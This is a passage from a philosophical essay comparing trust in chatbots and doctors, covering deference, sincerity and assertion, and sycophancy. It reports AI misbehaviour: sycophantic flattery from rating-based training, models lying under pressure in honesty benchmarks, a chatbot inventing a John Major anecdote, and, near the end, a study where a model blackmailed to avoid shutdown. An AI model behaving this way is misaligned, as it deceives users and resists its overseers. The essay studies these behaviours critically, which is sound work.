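- both are wrong on 3 (0.1 × 0.3).

They disagree on 34 questions, and the source is right on 27 of them. When they disagree, the probability that the source is right is therefore

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79.

When the user and the source disagree, a user who adds the source's answer to their own reasons should be about 79% confident in it, while a user who preempts, replacing their own reasons with the source's answer, would be 90% confident. On the 66 questions where they agree, the source is right 63 times, or about 95% of the time, so 90% is too low. The 90% figure is correct as an average over all 100 questions, but it doesn't reflect what the user can learn from agreeing or disagreeing with the source.

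Both users would accept the source's answer, because 79% is well above even odds. The difference between their estimates matters when a mistake could cause serious harm. Suppose the source says two medicines are safe to take together, but the patient's own reading suggests otherwise. With the numbers above, the chance of danger is 21% on the total evidence view and 10% under preemption. A patient might take both pills if the risk were 10%, but call a pharmacist first if it were 21%.

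But people can overestimate their own accuracy. If the source is right 90% of the time, the results for users of different accuracy are as follows:

| User's real accuracy | Source right when they disagree | Source right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 95% |
| 60% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 93% | 86% |

A user who claims 70% accuracy but does no better than a coin toss will put the source's chance of being right at 79% when they disagree, but the real chance is 90%. The preempting user gets this right, because a coin toss adds no information. If the user's real accuracy is 60%, the total evidence calculation is about six points too low and preemption is about four points too high. Preemption can therefore be the better policy for people who misjudge their own accuracy, even when their reasons have some value.

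Users can also overestimate the source. A chatbot might get 90% of neatly worded test questions right but only 75% of the questions that patients actually type. In a disagreement with a user who really is right 70% of the time, the chatbot would be right only 56% of the time. Preemption doesn't protect against this error, because the preempting user assumes the 90% figure is accurate.

The user's and the model's errors may not be independent either. A user who learned about medicines from the same websites as the model may share its mistakes. In the extreme case, the user makes every mistake the model makes and also gets another 20 questions in 100 wrong. They then disagree only on those 20, and the model is right on all of them.

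### Whether preemption is worse with AI than with doctors

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. One objection is that authorities can overlook something a layperson knows, such as a herbal remedy that nobody asked about. Lange thinks an AI system's statistical success makes such oversights more dangerous, because users will assume the system has already considered their reasons, whereas a human expert's fallibility is easier to detect.

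Patients can make the same assumption about doctors, particularly eminent ones, and a short appointment leaves little time to correct it. With a chatbot, the patient can mention the remedy and ask again within seconds, if it occurs to them that it might matter. Lange's claim is partly a prediction about how much people actually defer, which experiments would need to test. The claim is also an objection to treating a source as infallible, but preemption doesn't require that.

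Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities by making it hard for them to reassess the authorities they have learned to trust. Lange fears that AI systems could do this less visibly, by shaping what users see. He adds that these systems show none of the hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning that exposes a failing human expert.

That description no longer fits chatbots, many of which show their reasoning and can express doubt. But these signs may not protect users. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning makes a system seem more human and more knowledgeable, which encourages people to defer to it. The signs are unreliable in doctors too, since a doctor can be confident and wrong. Hardwig also warned that experts may cover for their colleagues.

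Lange's argument about scale is stronger. A doctor with a mistaken belief misleads her own patients, who may hear something different from the next doctor, but a popular model can give the same wrong answer to millions of people. The closest human equivalent is a mistaken clinical guideline.

Preemption also leaves people without reasons of their own. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, because human experts share a framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasoning, while many AI systems return only a result. He imagines a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily, and who stops using her own medical reasoning. If a colleague had made the diagnosis, she could have assessed the colleague's reasons.

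A patient in the same position loses less. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a 2022 Cambridge doctoral thesis, gives the example of a physician who explains how she chose the drugs, doses and timings for a cancer treatment. The patient probably lacks the expertise to tell whether the explanation supports the treatment. For laypeople, then, this objection applies to deferring to doctors almost as much as to deferring to AI.

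### Deferring with exceptions

Lange's own proposal is a version of the total evidence view. Users should defer to an AI system that has a well-established advantage over them, except in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
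- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These exceptions would be sensible for doctors too, but the first is harder to apply to a chatbot. A dermatologist's title shows her field, and she will usually send a patient with chest pain to someone else. A general chatbot will take questions about skin, hearts and tax, and may sound equally confident whether or not anyone has tested it on those subjects.

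The proposal is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a source that is right 90% of the time. The user is not comparably reliable, and if the user also has no evidence that the source overlooked, none of Lange's exceptions applies and the user should defer. If deferring means accepting the source's answer, adding up the evidence gives the same result. If deferring means being 90% confident in that answer, Lange's rule is preemption with exceptions.

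He concedes that few current AI systems will easily qualify for this kind of deference. They would need sustained accuracy, ongoing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical testing can come close. Many doctors would also struggle to meet the standard, since few could tell a patient how often their advice is right.

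Lange hopes his approach would keep doctors from losing their skills, because they would have to keep looking for exceptions. If a doctor who is right 70% of the time without help disagrees with the system, her disagreement is some evidence that the system is wrong. If years of deferring reduced her accuracy to 50%, her disagreement would no longer be evidence, and the system's mistakes would be harder to catch.

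## Sincerity: whether an AI system vouches for what it says

A doctor, a chatbot and a thermometer can each be right 90% of the time, but a person who tells someone something also seems to give her word that it is true. In an example from Graham's (2020) review of a book by the philosopher Richard Moran, Sang-Hee tells Graham that the store closes early tonight, and he believes her and changes his plans. Philosophers disagree about why her telling him is a good reason to believe it.

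### What a speaker's word adds

Moran answered in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that Sang-Hee has taken responsibility for the truth of her statement. On this assurance view, which Edward Hinchman also defends, her taking responsibility is itself a reason to believe her, different in kind from ordinary evidence such as seeing the shop's lights go off.

Moran drew on Paul Grice, who compared two ways of telling a man that his wife is too familiar with someone else. A photograph would inform the husband even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene informs him only if he realises that somebody means to tell him something with it. Speech is like the drawing. Moran also noticed that evidence normally loses its value once people learn that someone planted it, whereas a statement has value because the speaker made it on purpose. If a doctor mumbled "they're safe together"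 in her sleep, her patient would learn little about the medicines. If she says it in answer to the patient's question, she makes herself answerable for it, and if the patient's sister doubts the advice, the patient can refer her to the doctor.

The evidential view treats a statement as a sign, like a rash or a thermometer reading, whose value depends on how reliable it is. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, traces this approach to David Hume, who thought people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker added that hearers should judge whether a speaker is sincere and competent. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the hearer should ask whether the best explanation is that she is joking, is mistaken or really saw them.

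Sincerity matters on the evidential view only because it affects accuracy. Suppose a doctor's beliefs about which medicines interact are right 95% of the time. She says what she believes 98% of the time and the opposite otherwise, whether or not the belief is right. The share of her answers that are true is then

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.93.

An answer from a chatbot that is right 93% of the time would be equally good evidence, and nobody would need to ask whether the chatbot was sincere. On the assurance view, however, a patient who asked the chatbot would still not have anyone's word that the medicines are safe.

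An obvious objection to the assurance view is that an ill-informed speaker can confidently vouch for a false claim. Moran allowed for this by holding that an assurance is a good reason only if the speaker is in a position to give it. Jennifer Lackey raised a harder case, the eavesdropper. A nurse who overhears the doctor telling the patient that the medicines are safe seems to have as much reason as the patient to believe it, though the doctor gave the nurse no assurance.

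The eavesdropper example suggests that the evidential view is right about how confident to be. But the patient has a complaint against the doctor that the nurse does not have, and the assurance view explains why. Giving one's word can also affect accuracy, because a doctor who expects people to hold her to her answer has a reason to check it. Some philosophers therefore describe speakers as staking their reputations on what they say.

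### Lies, honest mistakes and bullshit

A doctor could give the same false answer in three states of mind. If she relied on an outdated reference work, she made an honest mistake, because she said what she believed. If she knew the drug combination was dangerous but wanted to hide an earlier prescribing error, she lied. On the traditional definition, lying means saying something one believes to be false so that the hearer will believe it. If she did not know whether the combination was safe but said "yes, that's fine" to keep the appointment short, she was bullshitting.

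The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter ignores it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit need not be false. The bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. The hurried doctor lets her patient think that she has considered the question, which is misleading even if the medicines happen to be safe.

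The chatbot is harder to classify. To have lied, it must have had a belief about the medicines and meant to mislead the patient. To have made an honest mistake, it must have said what it believed. Bullshit seems to fit better, since it requires only a lack of concern for the truth.

### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit because ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth. They include its correct answers, since many human bullshitters are often right too. Their argument works whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it.

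They called this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing. They also argued, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces "hard" bullshit, which does require such an intention. They reasoned that developers selected the model for its ability to pass as a normal partner in conversation, and that on some theories of mind a function acquired through selection is close to an intention. They disliked calling a chatbot's falsehoods "hallucinations" because the word suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has gone wrong. In their view, the model produces true and false sentences in the same way.

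Fisher (2024) replied that a thing with no mind may not be able to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because it may not count as saying anything. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi," for example, are not greeting anyone. To avoid this problem, she proposed defining "mindless bullshitting" as giving a factual answer to a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. A model that only generates likely words meets this definition, but one that first checks its answer or looks it up does not.

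In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, which she had no reason to think had happened. It described the foliage, the laughter and Major's good-natured smile. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident. The change may not have lasted, since other users could still get false stories from similar questions. But it shows that bullshitting in this sense isn't inevitable.

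Fisher's test is easy to pass because it requires neither a correct answer nor a reliable source. If the chatbot looked up the two medicines in an outdated database, it wasn't bullshitting, and neither was the doctor who used the old reference work. Fisher even accepts that a model that checked its answers and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting, though it might be doing something like lying.

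Another reply is that Hicks, Humphries and Slater described a model trained to continue text, whereas developers now also reward models for being right. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that a language model may acquire the function of describing the world if developers fine-tune it for correctness or for sticking to its sources. By contrast, *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards politeness to users over truth. Its example is a model that tells someone their meeting is at 3 PM without access to their calendar.

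In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so training can reward the correct one. But a person rating an answer about two medicines may not know whether it is correct, and may reward it just for being clear and reassuring. Researchers have measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, separately from ordinary error.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied two models from the LLaMA family and found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is some evidence against the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) that nothing inside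 a language model separates true continuations from false ones.

This makes it hard to claim that language models cannot take account of truth. But it doesn't show that their answers always reflect the truth, since a liar also keeps track of it.

### Whether a language model asserts anything

People who lie, bullshit or make an honest mistake are all normally making assertions. To assert something is to present it as true and become answerable for its truth or, on an influential view described by Neri Marsili, to commit oneself to it. If the chatbot asserted that the medicines were safe, it did some of what the doctor did. If it asserted nothing, its sentence might still be useful to the patient, but not because the chatbot vouched for it.

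The simplest argument that chatbots cannot assert anything is that they have no beliefs or intentions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues this way, and adds that a chatbot could not apologise even if it could assert, because an apology also requires social standing and beliefs about oneself. OpenAI, too, has argued in court that ChatGPT lacks intent. But liars assert things they don't believe, so the argument cannot require that speakers believe everything they assert. A better requirement, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that a speaker making an assertion must be able to decide whether to say what she believes.

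Williams and Bayne answer that belief may come in degrees. It is also unclear whether animals, infants or people with delusions have full beliefs, and internal states like those Marks and Tegmark found do part of what beliefs do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so a better experiment may not settle them.

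Butlin and Viebahn's argument doesn't depend on belief. They treat assertion as a social practice with rules, and hold that only something that others can sanction for breaking the rules can take part. As Williams and Bayne report it, sanctioning a speaker has three requirements:

- Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

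Chatbots can meet the first condition, because users notice which ones are reliable. Some may meet the second, since human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility can be bad only for something that is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer changes in response to complaints, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

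One might object that some people don't care about their credibility. A doctor who retires tomorrow may have no reputation left to protect, yet she still asserts that the medicines are safe. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is the kind of being others can sanction, even if they are unlikely to. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing is good or bad for a chatbot, which is plausible but is about consciousness and interests rather than language.

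### Assertion in its own right

Williams and Bayne take seriously the case that chatbots make assertions, because chatbots do much of what people do when they assert things. People use chatbots largely because their answers are informative. Nobody objects to false sentences in a chatbot's short story, but the same sentences would be a fault in an answer to a factual question, which suggests that the chatbot presents only some of what it writes as fact. Chatbots also defend and explain their answers, and withdraw them when shown to be wrong.

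Language models also seem to have some grasp of the rules of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines how they handle Moore's paradox, in which a sentence such as "it's raining, but I don't believe it is" could be true but would be strange to assert. The experiment compared what models treated as possible for an imagined speaker, Robin, with several sets of rules. Most models seemed to assume that Robin may assert only what she believes, rather than anything that is true or that her evidence supports. But a model could grasp how speakers behave without being sincere itself, just as a novelist can describe an honest character without being honest.

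Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings, and that a more abstract theory could include machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever have neither supplied such a theory nor shown that it would be better. They propose instead that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is doing something like asserting, though she may only partly understand the word and the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots also have some features of asserters, but in a different combination from toddlers.

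Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that something can be partly an assertion, any more than it can be partly a bet. The toddler example makes this less convincing. But proto-assertion gives the patient little of what the assurance view describes. A parent who hears "zoo!" learns where the child went by combining the word with what they already know, and wouldn't hold her responsible if she had been to a farm. A chatbot may have far more information than the toddler but be no more able to take responsibility for what it says.

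Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility for a chatbot's speech seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He sees a dilemma in this: either chatbots don't speak at all, or people need a broader notion of responsibility. The broader notion would achieve little if calling the chatbot responsible for its answer about the medicines changed nothing about what the patient could demand, or from whom.

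### Speaking for the provider

Perhaps the provider makes the assertion and the chatbot only delivers it. Philip Nickel compared talking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to a shop for flour. She says the words, but her father is making the request. Similarly, in an example from Green and Michel, a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines stands behind those fines. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf.

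But the father knew what he wanted his daughter to say, whereas nobody at the company behind a general chatbot had any view about the patient's two medicines. Williams and Bayne also raise a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy merely reads out a script, the words are entirely someone else's, but a chatbot does more than that. If a proxy is free to choose what to say, like a spokesman at a press conference, then the proxy also makes assertions, about what the principal thinks. Treating a chatbot as this second kind of proxy therefore leaves open whether it can assert anything.

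A provider could still promise in advance to take responsibility for every answer. This would be more like a warranty than an assertion, but it would give the patient somebody to complain to, which is much of what makes a doctor's word valuable. Without such a promise, a provider has probably not asserted anything about the medicines.

### Conversation as make-believe

Mallory (2023) starts from the view that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On many theories of language, words have meaning because a speaker intends something by them or follows social conventions, and a chatbot does neither. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the same conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have.

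People nevertheless learn things from chatbots. Mallory explains this by comparing conversation with a chatbot to make-believe, in which the chatbot is a prop for a character who speaks. Make-believe can teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the Italian town of Crotone is on the arch of the boot imagines Italy as a boot, and so learns where Crotone is. A user can likewise imagine that a chatbot is telling them the capital of Burkina Faso and learn that it is Ouagadougou. The user needn't be deluded to do this, just as a theatre audience can imagine that a banana is the dagger that stabs Caesar without believing it.

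*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view, that chatbot sentences have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that chatbots perform speech acts. This view seems right in the case of the two medicines. The patient complains that the answer was false, and a meaningless string of words can't be false. Developers who say they want honest models also need models to be able to get things right or wrong.

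Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes a chatbot just a more convincing prop than a calculator, when the difference between them seems to go deeper. The account also doesn't describe every user well. A patient who swallows both pills is not obviously pretending. And if the patient is pretending, the chatbot has given its assurance only within the pretence, even though the medicines really do interact.

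### Informants and thermometers

These disputes matter for how people should treat a chatbot's answer when deciding what to believe. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. People ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know, and they challenge her and accept her corrections. They check a mere source, such as a thermometer, for accuracy but not for honesty.

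Sanford Goldberg drew a related contrast between beliefs based on testimony and beliefs based on instruments. A person who testifies is subject to standards of good reasoning. If a doctor reasoned carelessly, the patient's belief is flawed too, however carefully the patient chose the doctor. A thermometer doesn't reason, so the only reasoning to assess is the user's, in particular whether they had good grounds for expecting it to be accurate.

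On Goldberg's contrast, what makes the patient's belief a good one depends on how the chatbot is classified. If it is an instrument, the patient needs evidence that it is accurate on questions like this one. If it is a testifier, how it handles the question also matters. Ori Freiman proposes an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony". Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible*, argues that this category is unnecessary and that AI systems can give testimony. DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but not credible testifiers of the ordinary kind.

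Users often ask a chatbot "are you sure?" and, without deciding to, take the reply as they would take a doctor's. A doctor who stands by her answer when a patient challenges it has usually reconsidered it, and she has more to lose if she is wrong a second time. A chatbot may also recheck its answer, but its training may just have made it likely to repeat itself or back down. Until tests show how often its second answers are better than its first, users are safer treating "yes, I'm sure" as one more output from the same system rather than as a personal assurance.

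*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a substitute for a speaker who vouches. Jülich argues that when the stakes are high, as when a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary has engaged in serious corruption, even a reliable chatbot should give a flat yes or no only with a certificate showing what entitles it to that answer, which auditors can check and the public can contest. For the two medicines, the certificate might be a dated entry in a drug-interaction database. Most patients couldn't judge the entry, but they could show it to a pharmacist, who could tell them whether it was out of date.

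## What shapes the advice: duties, incentives and flattery

An adviser can be sincere and still give slanted advice. A doctor who has learned about a drug mainly from the company that sells it may honestly believe it is the best one available. A patient therefore has reason to ask what might bias the doctor's advice, as well as whether the doctor believes it. Even if a chatbot has no beliefs, its users have the same reason to ask what might bias its advice.

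### Duties and payments

Professions deal with this problem partly by imposing a duty. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of her own within their relationship. A lawyer may not urge a client to settle so that she can clear the case before her holiday. Courts in different countries disagree about how far doctors are fiduciaries in law, but doctors have much the same duty under medical ethics. The duty matters most to laypeople, because a client who could judge the settlement himself would need less protection.

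An adviser has a conflict of interest when another interest could influence her judgment, whether or not it does. *Interaction between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, a review of research, contrasts the physician's main goal of promoting the patient's interests with the industry's goal of making a profit. In the United States, drug and device makers give physicians more than $2 billion a year in direct personal payments, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*. These are most often meals, travel, lodging, and fees for speaking or consulting.

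*Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) compared industry payments to doctors with their prescribing under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Of 725,169 prescribers in 2013, 47.1% had received a payment. Physicians who were paid received $1,750 on average, but the median was $138, so a few received very large sums while many received little more than the price of some meals. In the 12 specialties it examined, doctors who received more also tended to have higher prescribing costs. *Industry Payments to Physician Specialists Who Prescribe Repository Corticotropin* (Hartung, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) looked at 235 specialists who often prescribed that drug. The drug's maker had paid 88% of them and given more than a fifth over $10,000.

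These figures don't show whether the payments or the prescribing came first. A company has an obvious reason to court doctors who already prescribe its drug. But several studies have used methods designed to separate cause from effect, and *Pharmaceutical industry payments* concludes that they strongly suggest payments do change what doctors prescribe. Most of that research concerned choices between equivalent drugs, where the patient's health may not suffer. If even small payments have an effect, doctors probably don't notice it, since few would knowingly change a prescription for so little money.

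Reputation can encourage a doctor to give accurate advice, because one known for bad advice loses patients and referrals. But patients mostly judge what they can see, such as whether she listened and whether they left feeling better. If the two medicines slowly damage a patient's kidneys, the patient may never connect the damage with her advice. A doctor who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to be agreeable with every patient, but to be accurate only where mistakes will come to light. She might prescribe an antibiotic for a cold because the patient expected one.

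### How training on approval rewards flattery

Training can push a chatbot towards agreeable answers, much as a free lunch can sway a human expert's advice. In post-training, developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers to the same question. They use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

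Suppose the question comes from a patient who hopes to take both medicines tonight. One answer correctly tells them not to, and the other cheerfully says it is fine. Suppose also that raters spot the mistake 30% of the time and otherwise choose the more pleasant answer. The false answer then wins 70% of the comparisons. In the formula that developers commonly use, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

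P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. To predict a 70% preference, the reward model has to score the false answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Training the chatbot towards high scores then makes false reassurance more likely, although no rater wanted a false answer and nobody at the company asked for one. If the raters were pharmacists who spotted the mistake 80% of the time, the correct answer would score higher, by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. So how much flattery this kind of training produces depends heavily on what the raters know.

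Ordinary users also reward agreement, and they tend to trust a source more when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic models in imagined and live conversations. Confidence in the model's capability and reliability was 6% higher for the sycophantic model in the imagined conversations and 8% higher in the live ones. Belief in its integrity was 6% and 9% higher, respectively. These differences are modest, but they go in the wrong direction, because the sycophantic model agreed with people too readily.

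*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of one, which lasted three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. When people could choose between styles of response, most chose the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

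However, more flattery may not increase trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with a model in its ordinary form or with one of three personas, two sycophantic to different degrees and one objective. People trusted the ordinary model most, rating it 4.26 on average, compared with 3.73 for the objective persona. They also rated the objective persona lower for respect, so its manner may explain some of the difference in trust. A model that delivered bad news kindly, as a doctor can, might lose less trust by being accurate.

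A provider's commercial aims can strengthen the effect, even if the provider doesn't want its chatbot to flatter people. If a company tries two versions of a chatbot on the public and keeps the one that people return to more often, it may be selecting the more flattering one. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. That is the right promise, but outsiders will find it hard to check. American law requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, so a patient can look up what a doctor received, but not how far figures on returning customers influenced a chatbot's training.

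### Instructions the user never sees

The company that runs a chatbot can also change its advice directly, through the system message. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a pharmacy chain that told its chatbot to favour its own brand of painkiller would be much harder to catch, because each answer would look reasonable on its own.

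OpenAI's rules only partly restrict such instructions. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that both users and developers can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI says that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change of factual stance transparent. That is true when the user gives the instruction, but an instruction in a system message is transparent only to the company that wrote it. Stricter rules cover direct physical harm, so they should stop a pharmacy from hiding a dangerous drug interaction. They would do less to stop it from slanting a comparison between two safe painkillers.

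Doctors have employers too, and a hospital may, without telling patients, instruct its staff to try cheaper drugs first. But a doctor who thinks the cheaper drug is wrong for a patient has a professional duty that outranks her employer's policy, and she can refuse to prescribe it.

The best evidence on how far hidden instructions change people's minds comes from a field experiment on politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to a chatbot platform they had built. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group kept using the ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,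 whenever the subject arose naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

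One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the covert group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But that can't be the whole explanation. If the instruction had no effect on the other 40%, its average effect on the people it reached was about

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations,

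which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot mentioned basic income in passing, at most once in a session, and passing remarks seem to be weak. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it had time to fade.

The experiment is reassuring about politics, and it fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasive power AI systems show in studies has not appeared in the real world. It is less reassuring about medicines, because a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together has already raised the subject, so a slanted chatbot doesn't need the conversation to turn to it. Another experiment on the same platform is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give either a favourable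 view or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Patients asking a factual question may be easier to sway than voters, since they often have no existing opinion to defend.

### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model was responding to pressure or lacked the information. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish the two causes. They argued that many supposed tests of honesty had measured accuracy instead.

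The tester first asks the model a question neutrally and treats the answer as the model's belief, leaving aside whether models can have beliefs. The tester then puts the model in a situation that encourages a false answer and compares the two answers. Suppose a model answers, when asked neutrally, that two medicines are dangerous together. If it then tells an anxious patient who has already swallowed them that they are safe, it is dishonest by this standard. A model that answers that they are safe both times is honest but wrong.

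Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. Later work with the same method gave mixed results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that about 83% of the models tested yielded to pressure, with large differences between models of similar size and accuracy. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most of the models tested gave honest answers around 45% of the time, but OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. Developers have since released more capable models, but these results give no reason to assume that the newer models are more honest just because they know more.

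The scores should be interpreted carefully because the test covers several kinds of pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the system message privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. A dishonest pharmacy could write such a message. In other scenarios, the model is asked to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. A model that writes disinformation for someone who requested it hasn't deceived that person, though it may help to deceive others. A low score therefore partly reflects obedience, and a patient would learn more from the results for the first kind of scenario alone.

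The test also uses single questions, but people often consult chatbots over long conversations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' honesty scores with how often they won a game by deceiving the other players. GPT-5 scored high for honesty and won about as often as the average model, but 12 models were too few to establish any relationship between the two.

Researchers would struggle to test doctors this way, since a doctor would remember the first question and realize what they were testing. Studies of industry payments to doctors are perhaps the nearest equivalent. They show that something influenced the prescriptions, but researchers can't use them to distinguish doctors who knowingly gave second-best advice from those who had come to believe it.

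### Whether a published specification can do the work of an oath

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, suggests that honesty could require an AI adviser, even one without goodwill, not to nudge people towards a particular choice, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to expertise it lacks. Löschke calls such an adviser credible. To be trustworthy, it would also need to care about everything that is good for the person asking. Patients might want both honesty and this concern from a doctor, but from a chatbot they may want only accurate information to use in their own decision.

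Some providers now publish similar standards. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision that groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following professional norms. The revised spec also includes an instruction not to say what the model thinks people want to hear, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised spec.

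Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. One such conflict is between pleasing people and overruling them. The revised Spec warns against optimising for "immediate approval", but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Instead, the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. For the two medicines, the model would state the danger plainly, as a good doctor would, even if the patient is hoping for a yes.

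Writing down a standard is easier than training a model to meet it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested an older model in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could commit blackmail to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

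In the most efficient training material, the AI faced no temptations. It gave thoughtful advice to users who described their own ethical dilemmas. Three million word fragments of this material worked as well as about 85 million of the other kind, and the resulting model also did better in a broader check of behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents discussing a specification can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described.

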